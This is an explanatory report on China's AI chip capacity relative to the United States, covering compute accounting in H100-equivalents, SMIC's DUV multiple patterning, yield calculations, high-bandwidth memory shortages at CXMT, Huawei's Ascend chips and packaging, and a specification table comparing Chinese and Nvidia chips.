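# Chinese AI chip capacity and the race with the United States

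## AI chips and how computing capacity is counted

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI models. American companies design the most powerful ones, and since October 2022 US export controls have kept most of those out of China. Chinese companies, led by Huawei, make their own AI chips, but the controls also restrict their access to foreign memory and chipmaking tools. The number and quality of these chips matter because compute, the processing power available for AI, limits how large a model a developer can train and how many people can use it.

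The argument over how fast to build AI therefore depends largely on claims about how close China is to the United States. An American developer that stops for safety testing may lose its lead if China is a few months behind, but has time to test if China is years behind. Trade policy also depends on estimates of this gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites Huawei's failure to catch the American chip designer Nvidia and recommends keeping export controls. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) estimate how much sales of one older Nvidia chip would shrink the American advantage in compute, and warn against the loss.

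Estimates of China's computing capacity are uncertain. *How Much Compute Does China Have*, an attempt by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, to add up every chip, concedes that no tight range is possible and that people judge the export controls on hunches because they lack a credible figure. Some of the disagreement is about facts that nobody outside the companies knows, but much of it arises because people count different things in different units.

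### The parts of an AI chip

The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Its speed depends on how many arithmetic units it holds, how fast they run and whether data reach them in time. The largest practical die is about 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI and computing. Designers who want more arithmetic units in one chip therefore set several dies side by side. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, has one logic die, while its B300 from 2025 has two. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, also has two.

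High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic die. It consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another, and it holds the model and its intermediate results. An H100 has five of these stacks and a B300 has eight. Packaging connects the memory to the logic die by mounting both on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, where thousands of very short wires carry data between them. Ordinary memory on a circuit board has far fewer and longer wires, so it supplies data at a much lower rate.

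In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others over a connection called NVLink. It can send only 100 gigabytes a second outside the rack.

Hardly any company makes all of these parts, and the two supply chains differ in who does what.

| Part or task | US-led supply chain | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google (with Broadcom) | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin |
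| Logic die | TSMC | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
| Links between chips | Nvidia's NVLink | Huawei's UnifiedBus |

The label "US-led" is loose, because TSMC is Taiwanese and SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. The United States mostly contributes design. Google, for instance, designs the architecture of its own AI chip, Broadcom turns that into a physical layout, and TSMC manufactures it, according to Epoch AI's notes on chip sales. The Chinese column has no gaps, but its entries are not equally strong. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) finds that China cannot yet make either logic or memory at the quality and volume it needs. China is strong in packaging, since foreign companies have sent their chips there for assembly for decades. The US-led side even depends on China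 for optical modules, the parts that carry data between machines as light. Newswav's *From optical modules to chips* cites the research firm LightCounting for the claim that seven of the world's ten largest vendors of these modules are Chinese. Huawei wants to own the logic, the memory and the packaging itself, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

### Training, inference and the need for many chips

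Training builds a model from data. The chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure its errors, and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Because all the data are available at the start, engineers can split them into large batches that keep the arithmetic units busy, so arithmetic speed usually limits training.

Inference means running the finished model for a user, and it has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the user's whole input at once, which again is heavy on arithmetic. During decode, the model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each token. If the weights fill 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, the chip can read the weights 40 times a second, so a single user gets at most 40 tokens a second, however fast the logic die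 is. Serving several users with each read helps, but requests arrive unpredictably and people do not like to wait. Memory speed therefore usually limits decode and leaves arithmetic units idle.

Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, takes tens of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI. A single chip could not hold the model, and it would need 5,000 years to do the work that 20,000 chips do in three months. The chips have to work on the same job simultaneously and exchange results as they go, and they spend more time waiting for data from one another as their number grows. For training, ten thousand chips scattered among a hundred owners therefore cannot replace ten thousand in one well-connected building. Inference is easier to spread out, because separate machines can answer separate users.

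The performance of a single chip matters less than it seems. Khan and colleagues point out that a buyer with weaker chips can link more of them together, so what matters is the cost of a given amount of performance. In December 2025 they estimated that a training cluster of H200s, which are H100s with better memory, would cost about 50 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. That extra cost is substantial but not prohibitive, so total compute is more informative than the specifications of the best chip.

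### The H100-equivalent

The usual unit for adding up chips of different strength is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both calculate it by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. (8-bit arithmetic stores each number in eight bits. Using fewer bits makes calculation faster but less precise.) Nvidia's H20, which the company weakened for the Chinese market, reaches 296 trillion and so counts as 0.15 of an H100.

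The Ascend 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the comparison has to use 16-bit speeds instead. Its published rating is about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the H100's is about 989 trillion:

800 ÷ 989 ≈ 0.8

One 910C is thus about 0.8 H100-equivalents, and ten thousand are about 8,000. ChinaTalk's chip counts imply a slightly lower ratio of 0.77. Khan and colleagues put the H200's processing power about 32 percent above the 910C's, which implies 0.76 because the H200 and H100 calculate at the same speed. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty over how many chips exist.

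Some estimates of Chinese capacity use equivalents of Nvidia's B300 as their unit. Nvidia rates the chip at 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second on its own and 5,000 trillion in the GB300 version used in its 72-chip racks, or 2.3 and 2.5 times an H100, respectively. Since most of these chips ship in racks, one B300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents from here on.

The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2025) is the one exception, because it defines the B300-equivalent differently. The paper is the source of several widely quoted figures and comes from a think tank that favours tight controls. It uses total processing performance, the measure in the US export rules, which multiplies a chip's speed at each precision by the number of bits and takes the highest result. For the H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The B300 scores highest in 4-bit arithmetic,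 at 15,000 × 4, or 60,000, which is 3.8 times as much. Converting the institute's figures back into H100-equivalents therefore requires multiplying by 3.8, and using 2.5 instead understates the Chinese chips by a third. For example, the institute counts a 910C as 0.2 B300-equivalents, which gives the familiar 0.76 H100-equivalents at 3.8 but only 0.5 at 2.5.

The B300's 4-bit rating also overstates its practical advantage over older chips. As of December 2025, Khan and colleagues knew of no flagship model trained in 4-bit arithmetic, and older chips can get part of the benefit by storing weights in 4 bits while calculating in 8. If developers learn to train in 4 bits at scale, an 8-bit count will understate the gap between American and Chinese compute.

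H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed, so chips with the same count can perform very differently. Huawei sells its Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic die. Both are rated at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so each counts as 0.5 H100-equivalents. But one version reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second and the other at 4. With the 100-gigabyte model from above, the first could give a single user 16 tokens a second and the second 40. The H20 counts for less than a sixth of an H100, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better at inference because of its generous memory.

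H100-equivalents also leave out networking and software. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as many tokens per chip under one inference program as under another. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so a Huawei chip probably delivers a smaller share of its rated speed in practice. Reliability matters too, though there is less evidence about it. Khan and colleagues describe Huawei's software as prone to malfunctions that are hard to fix in large clusters, and owners of smuggled Nvidia chips cannot get repairs from Nvidia. A count in H100-equivalents therefore probably overstates what Chinese chips can do in training. For inference, it can overstate or understate their performance, depending on their memory.

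### Output, stock and use

"China's computing capacity" can mean yearly output, owned stock or usable compute. Yearly output is the capacity of the chips Chinese companies make in a year. Owned stock is the capacity Chinese companies and state bodies have accumulated, whether they made it, imported it or had it smuggled in, minus whatever has worn out. Usable compute is the working part of that stock, plus what they rent abroad, minus what they rent out to foreigners. A country with low output can still have a large stock if it imports many chips, and it can use far more capacity than it owns if it rents enough abroad.

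Researchers keep these measures separate, but people who quote their work often mix them up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, and the institute tracks chip sales, owners and users in separate datasets. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of smuggling, covers only chips that physically entered China and leaves out foreign data centres with Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's total includes those data centres, so it would be a mistake to compare it with a figure for chips inside China as if both measured the same thing.

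A data centre in Malaysia that a Chinese firm rents is the most important of the cases that are hard to count. ChinaTalk names a cluster in Johor that links ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, with the American cloud provider Oracle. If Oracle owns the chips and ByteDance rents them, they count towards China's usable compute while the contract runs, but not towards its chip output or stock. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes more generally that a machine's location does not determine who uses it. Only the rented share should count, because other customers may use the same data centre, and if each country claims all of it, the national totals will add up to more than the world has. Legal limits on sending Chinese data abroad look like the most serious obstacle to training large models on such remote machines. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can do so because of the connection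 delay, but the delay seems to matter less, since the heavy traffic in training runs between chips in the same building, however far away the engineers are.

Nvidia chips in a Hong Kong warehouse are not Chinese output, and whether they count towards China's stock depends on who owns them. If a Chinese company has bought them, they are part of the stock, but they add nothing to usable compute until they are installed and switched on. If a trader owns them and may still sell them elsewhere, they are not yet part of China's stock, and a count of chips that have left their lawful supply chain would include them too early. Epoch AI has to allow for this in its smuggling estimate, since some of the chips that suppliers allegedly diverted towards China may never have arrived. It faces similar uncertainty over Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported about 50,000 more Nvidia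 chips than Nvidia found at its sites. Those chips could be in China, in storage or somewhere else, and the low end of Epoch AI's range for them is zero.

When analysts took apart Huawei's Ascend 910C, they found logic dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Such a chip clearly belongs to China's stock, and to its usable compute once it is running. Whether it counts as Chinese output depends on the purpose of the count. Huawei designed and sold it, so it is part of Huawei's production for the year. But it is poor evidence of what China could make without foreign parts, because a company with a stockpile of foreign dies can raise production for a year or two and then have to stop. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress noted that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found foreign dies and memory, and thought it possible that China had not yet made such chips in volume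 from its own parts. Epoch AI expects the newer Ascend 950 to rely much more on SMIC. A figure for Chinese output should therefore be reported with the share that Chinese factories could have made without the foreign stockpile.

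## How China makes AI chips

A Chinese AI chip starts out on two sets of silicon wafers. SMIC, the country's leading foundry, prints the logic dies on one set. A memory company such as CXMT prints memory dies on the other, cuts them out and stacks them into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging company then mounts the logic and memory side by side on an interposer. Each chip needs all of these parts, so the scarcest one limits output.

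### Printing 7 nm-class circuits with DUV light

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate carrying the pattern for one layer of a circuit, onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The factory etches that pattern into the wafer, adds material for the next layer and repeats the process. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial producer of EUV machines and is not allowed to sell them to China. The best DUV machines use immersion, in which water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image. One immersion exposure is enough for 28 nm-class circuits, according to *Конкурент ASML* on the Ukrainian business site bin.ua, but 7 nm-class circuits need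 several rounds of patterning on the same layer.

In the simplest version, the factory exposes the layer a second time with a shifted mask, so that the new lines fall between the old ones. SMIC's finest layers need a more elaborate method called self-aligned quadruple patterning. The factory prints a coarse row of parallel ridges and coats it with a thin film. It etches the film off the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of each ridge, and then removes the ridges. Two thin walls now stand where each ridge stood, doubling the number of lines. Repeating the process on these walls doubles the number again. This produces only long parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into separate pieces.

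SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory, STEEL, cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip and found signs of this method (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*). SMIC makes the chip on N+3, its most advanced process in production. The fins of its transistors, thin upright strips of silicon that carry the current, are about 32 nm apart, which is consistent with printing a pattern at 128 nm spacing and dividing that spacing by four. The lowest layer of wires, spaced 32.5 nm apart, also appears to have needed quadruple patterning, and the two layers above it double patterning. TSMC's N6, a comparable process that does use EUV, spaces its lowest wires about 40 nm apart and needs no quadruple patterning.

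Each extra round takes machine time, and many need another mask. The rounds also have to line up almost perfectly, since a cut in the wrong place breaks a wire. In the Kirin chip, the lowest wires alternated between 21.5 and 24 nm wide, and their trenches narrowed more towards the bottom than those in the layers above. Small irregularities like these leave less room for other errors, though they do not make a chip faulty. Chipmakers that have a choice seem to prefer EUV. According to bin.ua, ASML's chief executive says some memory makers are replacing multiple patterning with a single EUV exposure because it is cheaper.

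SMIC's N+3 process belongs at the 7 nm end of the "5–7 nm class" in which Epoch AI places the company's best processes. STEEL Team and colleagues measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6. The teardown company TechInsights also found, in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, that N+3 falls well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Part of SMIC's density comes from layout. Each transistor has two fins, where early designs had three or four, which saves area but reduces the current the transistor can carry. SMIC also puts the electrical contact for each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC did not do in N6.

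SMIC's next process, N+4, would be a real equivalent of TSMC's 5 nm process. STEEL Team and colleagues suggest that SMIC could get there by running four wires through each row of cells instead of five and moving the transistors' gates from 57 to 54 nm apart, which they estimate would give about 138 million transistors per square millimetre. But at least one more wiring layer would then need quadruple patterning. No single step looks impossible, and Intel reached a similar gate spacing without EUV. But the difficulties add up, so N+4 will probably take longer than N+3 did and leave less margin for error. To go beyond N+4, SMIC would have to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which requires new machines and new ways of aligning the two sides.

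### SMIC's capacity and its machines

It is much less clear how many of these wafers SMIC can process in a month. In December 2026 the Hindustan Times described SMIC's capacity as limited and its expansion as slow, largely because it struggles to obtain high-end tools, but gave no wafer count. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. That total covers everything SMIC makes, so it is a poor guide to advanced capacity.

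SMIC will not remain the only important foundry. STEEL Team and colleagues report that the Chinese government has made it license its N+2 and N+3 processes to a rival, Hua Hong. Hua Hong still needs the machines to run them.

SMIC built its N+3 process on equipment it had bought before 2022, along with some domestic tools, according to 3DTested. American Affairs reports that SMIC has also come under pressure to push its foreign machines to their limits for Huawei's most advanced designs. Multiple patterning adds to the strain because each wafer passes through the lithography machine several times per layer, leaving less capacity for other wafers. Moving to a finer process can therefore reduce the number of wafers SMIC gets from the same machines.

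Lithography machines also need spare parts and skilled maintenance for as long as they run. A ban on servicing would therefore reduce Chinese factories' existing capacity, while a ban on new sales limits only its growth. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would restrict servicing and technical help for immersion machines at SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, as well as sales. Factories can stockpile some spare parts and train their own engineers, so the effect of a servicing ban would probably build up over months or years.

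China has started to make its own immersion lithography machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes a move in July 2026 from prototypes towards limited commercial use. According to a bin.ua article relaying a report by the American outlet The Information, the plan is for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers. ASML plans to deliver about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027. The Chinese machines use mostly domestic parts, but some critical parts still come from Japan, and the machines work more slowly than ASML's. A factory may also need many months to qualify a new machine for mass production.

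The 25 machines planned by the end of 2027 probably won't add much output before 2028. But the start of deliveries casts some doubt on a June 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Chinese immersion lithography would not enter commercial use until the mid-2030s. The forecast could still prove right if customers find the machines too slow or too unreliable for regular production. China is in a better position with the tools that deposit and etch material. Its companies have large sales of these tools, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Quadruple patterning depends heavily on deposition and etching, but it still needs a lithography machine for the first step.

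### The Chinese EUV projects

In December 2025, Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in China by reverse engineering ASML's design. The prototype, finished in early 2025, nearly filled a factory floor. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The builders took some components from older ASML machines, according to TrendForce's (2025) summary of the report. According to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, Beijing wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. In August 2026, James still described an EUV prototype that had not produced chips.

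The most concrete news since then is a prototype of the light source, one of the three main parts of an EUV machine. Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 and based on research at Tsinghua University, showed the prototype at an industrial fair in Shanghai in autumn 2026. It uses a laser to create a plasma that gives off EUV light. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the company claims 90 percent of the system is Chinese and estimates that mass production is three to five years away.

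The light source produces just over 15 watts, and the company says it can run for more than 100 hours without a break. The Russian technology site iXBT notes in *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) that commercial machines need hundreds of watts and have to run reliably for far longer. Each patch of wafer needs a certain dose of light, and a 15-watt source would take about 20 times as long as a 300-watt one to deliver it. That may be fast enough for experiments, but a chip factory working at that speed could not earn back the price of the machine.

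Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China is developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to the iXBT article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030. Even if the government meets its 2028 target for working chips from a prototype, a factory with enough machines to supply Huawei would come much later. SMIC will therefore have to rely on DUV for any AI chips it makes in the next few years.

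### How defects limit the number of good dies

A single speck of dust or broken wire can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is the yield, A the area of the die in square centimetres and D the average number of defects per square centimetre. A × D is then the average number of defects on a die, and the formula gives the chance that a particular die has none.

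Each of the two logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C measures about 665 square millimetres, or 6.65 square centimetres. A 300 mm wafer holds about 80 of them, excluding incomplete dies at the edge. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is exp(−0.665), or 51 percent, which leaves about 41 good dies. Epoch AI estimates that the dies of the newer Ascend 950 measure about 400 square millimetres, so about 143 fit on a wafer. The defect rates in the table are illustrative and were not measured at SMIC.

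| Defects per cm² | Yield at 665 mm² | Good dies per wafer | Yield at 400 mm² | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 41 | 67% | 96 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 21 | 45% | 64 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 3 | 14% | 19 |

Huawei's 910C and 950 each need two logic dies. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a wafer provides enough working dies for about 10 of the 910C or 32 of the 950. At 0.5, it provides enough for one or two of the 910C or nearly 10 of the 950. The 950's smaller die therefore helps more, proportionally, when the defect rate is high, which supports Epoch AI's guess that Huawei shrank the die to improve yield. SMIC's process is less mature than TSMC's, so Huawei could not expect SMIC to make dies as large as the 910C's as cheaply as TSMC.

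Reliable figures for SMIC's yield on AI chips are scarce. A TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested expects "significant yield challenges" on N+3, particularly because of its tightly spaced wires, but gives no percentage. Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of dies work for the Kirin 9020, an older Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. This implies a defect rate of −ln(0.7) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 per square centimetre. At that rate, 18 percent of the 910C's dies would work, or about 14 per wafer, and 35 percent of the 950's, or about 50 per wafer.

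The formula can underestimate or overestimate the share of dies that can be sold. Designers often include spare arithmetic units and switch off the broken ones, so some dies with a defect are still saleable. But the formula covers only scattered defects, and a badly aligned exposure can spoil a whole wafer at once. A die without defects may also run too slowly or use too much power.

The number of wafers Huawei needs depends on the yield. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million good dies. At 50 good dies per wafer, that is about 43,000 wafers a year, or 3,600 a month. Huawei would need 1,900 a month at 0.1 defects per square centimetre and 9,200 at 0.5. These figures don't include packaging losses.

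Phone chips need the same machines as AI chips. Making ten million chips a year the size of the Kirin 9030, about 140 square millimetres, would take around 2,700 wafers a month at the defect rate implied by Epoch AI's assumption. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, though not all of them need a chip from SMIC's newest process. Huawei could make fewer phones if it and the government wanted more AI chips badly enough.

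### Why high-bandwidth memory is hard to make

HBM consists of ordinary memory circuits stacked vertically. The factory etches narrow holes through each memory die and fills them with copper. These holes, called through-silicon vias, carry data up and down the stack. The factory then glues the wafer to a carrier to keep it from breaking, grinds it down to around 50 micrometres, and cuts out the dies. It stacks eight or twelve dies on a base die that manages the flow of data, and joins them with tiny bumps of solder.

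The memory dies in HBM do not need the latest lithography, according to Tom's Hardware's 2024 article *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*, so the lack of EUV is less of an obstacle here than in logic. But they are larger than ordinary memory dies, so fewer fit on a wafer, and stacking adds many chances to fail. *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı*, on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, says a stack can contain about 3,000 vias and reports that CXMT has had trouble with both the vias and the alignment of the layers. Heat is another problem, because the inner dies can shed it only through their neighbours.

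One bad layer can ruin a stack of eight. If each layer is added successfully 96 percent of the time, about 70 percent of finished stacks work. At 84 percent per layer, only 25 percent do. Actual failures are not spread so evenly, but this shows how a moderate weakness at each step leads to a very low final yield. For the same reason, CXMT could improve quickly once it fixes its worst steps.

The yields reported for SK Hynix and CXMT are close to these two cases. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* gives about 70 percent for SK Hynix and 20 to 30 percent for CXMT's HBM3E, the more advanced generation that CXMT began making in small amounts in 2026. For HBM3, which South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, the Hindustan Times reported in December 2026 that a fifth of CXMT's output was usable. DonanımHaber gives a production yield of 25 to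 30 percent and says that more stacks fail in later checks, so about 20 percent pass final approval. These figures all come from anonymous sources, and CXMT has not published its yields, but separate reports put them in the same low range.

The generations may also differ less than their names suggest. One person told Reuters that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. T-Head and Cambricon are among the companies testing CXMT's HBM3E, and they could use it in commercial chips in 2027, according to *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* in Tom's Hardware.

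CXMT has money and general experience in memory. It raised 57.9 billion yuan (about $8.6 billion) when it listed in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. In September it started mass production of its fifth generation of ordinary memory, according to Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum*. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT will increase the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. The number of usable stacks depends just as much on yield, and a wafer started in December doesn't become part of a finished AI chip until about five months later.

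CXMT also has a commercial reason to limit HBM production, though it gets less attention. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier, helped by high prices for ordinary memory. HBM uses wafers that could have made ordinary memory, and most of the HBM has to be thrown away. CXMT would probably make more money in the short run by not making HBM, so its HBM expansion may depend on government pressure or on customers willing to pay a high price.

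### The foreign stockpile and Huawei's own memory

Chinese companies bought a large supply of HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates the stockpile at 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each, mostly HBM2E from Samsung, a generation older than HBM3. An Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory and so needs eight of these:

1,000,000 usable stacks ÷ 8 = 125,000 chips

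The whole stockpile would therefore be enough for about 1.6 million chips if none were lost, but packaging ruins some. At the 80 percent packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, a million stacks make 100,000 working chips.

If Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stockpiled stacks, as Epoch AI assumes, it started with 10.4 million. It then made about 300,000 older Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Including packaging losses, these took 1.5 million and 6.1 million stacks, which left 2.8 million at the start of 2026. That is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it all during the year. Huawei's share is an assumption and the 13 million total is an estimate, so the supply could last somewhat longer or may already be gone. The remaining stacks also have limited use because they do not suit the faster version of the Ascend 950.

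Huawei has responded by designing its own memory. The Ascend 950 is its first AI chip with such memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, but the company has revealed little about how it is made. The two versions of the chip seem to use quite different technology. In a picture that supposedly shows the slower version, the 950PR, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch AI concludes they probably resemble LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones, which CXMT already makes in large amounts. The faster version, the 950DT, needs memory at least as fast as HBM3.

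Huawei can design the connections for its "own memory" and choose a memory standard that suits its chip, but someone still has to make the memory dies and stack them, so this is not a new source of supply. Epoch AI expects CXMT and XMC, a smaller memory company, to do this work, and some smuggled HBM to add to the supply. The Straits Times reports that Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and told customers that components are scarce.

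### Whether memory or logic is the tighter limit

Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's output in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, only 240,000 of them with HBM made in China. These are 950DTs with four stacks each, so Huawei's domestic supply comes to just under a million working stacks. At a yield of 20 percent, CXMT would have to start five million stacks, containing 40 million memory dies, to get a million that work.

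Logic for the same 240,000 chips requires far less capacity. The chips need 480,000 good dies, or about 800 wafers a month at 50 good dies a wafer. SMIC could free that many wafers by making about three million fewer phone chips a year. Even at 0.5 defects per square centimetre, it would need only about 2,100 wafers a month. SMIC can therefore make more than enough logic for all the HBM China produces, unless its yield is much worse than anything considered here.

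Chinese companies are also acting as if HBM is scarce. Chipmakers have paid several times the normal price for it through unofficial channels, according to Reuters, and CXMT is going ahead with a product even though most units fail. Huawei has chosen a slower kind of memory for half of its planned chips, which would make little sense if HBM were easy to get.

The 950PR needs no HBM, but it uses the same two logic dies as the 950DT. Huawei plans to make about 750,000 950PRs in 2026, which would take about 2,500 wafers a month at the same yield. If it responded to the memory shortage by making several million, SMIC's capacity to make logic dies could become the limit. The same would happen if CXMT's yields rose quickly, or if engineers found ways to run models with less memory per chip. Huawei will also rely more on SMIC as its stock of dies from TSMC runs out.

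Several analysts name more than one bottleneck. CEIAS points to lithography and memory, and TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced logic, HBM and packaging as severely constrained. They may all be right, since the number of chips and the performance of each chip can have different limits. At the end of 2026, HBM is clearly a tighter limit than logic on the number of chips with fast memory. Logic has more effect on each chip's performance, and it could also limit numbers once Huawei relies mainly on slower memory. The weakest part of this judgement is the estimate of SMIC's output, because both its wafer capacity and its yield on large dies are uncertain.

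### Packaging and LogicFolding

In packaging, each part must be placed correctly on the interposer and survive the heating that joins it to the rest. A 910C has two logic dies and eight memory stacks. If each of the ten attachments works 98 percent of the time, 82 percent of finished packages will work, close to the 80 percent that Epoch AI assumes. Each failed package also wastes scarce memory and logic that had already passed their tests.

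Packaging is a smaller problem for China than lithography or HBM, since Chinese companies have long experience with it and can still buy many of the machines. Huawei wants to use packaging to get around SMIC's limits. It plans to put more silicon into each package over the next few years and later to stack logic dies on top of one another, a technique it calls LogicFolding.

LogicFolding splits a single circuit across two layers and bonds them face to face, whereas ordinary packaging places two complete dies side by side. Signals can then travel a short distance between layers instead of a long way across the die, which saves time and power. The solder bumps used in HBM are too large for this, so Huawei needs hybrid bonding, which joins thousands of tiny copper pads directly. The Chinese company YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in flash memory, but flash dies run cooler and tolerate defects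 better than logic dies. According to Epoch AI, most bonding machines are not under export controls, but some of the tools for drilling and filling the vertical connections are. These controls could matter most when Huawei tries to stack more than two layers.

The first chip with LogicFolding is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei introduced in its high-end phones in 2026. Huawei reports that folding raised the chip's density by 54 percent and cut its power use by 41 percent. It also says the method will bring its chips to the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. That comparison is generous, because Huawei divides the number of transistors in all layers by the area of one layer. STEEL Team and colleagues point out that other companies' stacked chips would also look much denser if counted this way.

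Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030. Heat is a bigger problem in AI chips, which draw hundreds of watts where a phone chip draws perhaps 10, and in a stack much of that heat has to pass through a second layer of logic. Large dies also have much lower yields. Epoch AI assumes a 70 percent yield for a phone die, at which about half of two-layer stacks would have two good dies. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would yield 12 percent, and only one or two stacks in a hundred would work. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones, but it would then have to place each die separately with extreme precision, which is slower than bonding whole wafers.

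## How Chinese chips compare with American ones

SMIC's older process and China's shortage of fast memory both affect the finished chips. Huawei's individual chips are far behind Nvidia's. The gap narrows when Huawei links hundreds or thousands of chips into one system, but widens again in practical use because Nvidia's software gets more out of each chip. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, is confident only about the linked systems. He concedes that a single Ascend lags Nvidia's chips and that its software ecosystem differs, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (2026).

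### Published specifications

The speeds below are the companies' own peak ratings, in trillions of operations per second. A dash means that no comparable figure is available.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Power (W) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 | – | – | 128 | 3.2 | – | early 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 490 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 | 1.6 | up to 600 | early 2026 |
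| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 550 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 | 4.0 | – | late 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT (announced) | – | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 | 9.6 | – | early 2027 |
| Huawei Ascend 960PR (announced) | – | 2,000 | 8,000 | 192 | 2.4 | – | third quarter 2027 |
| Cambricon MLU370-X8 | 96 | 256 | – | 48 | 0.6 | 250 | 2022 |
| T-Head Zhenwu M890 | – | – | – | 144 | – | – | May 2026 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | – | 96 | 4.0 | 400 | 2024 |
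| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 141 | 4.8 | 700 | 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 (rack version) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,400 | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 22 | – | late 2026 |

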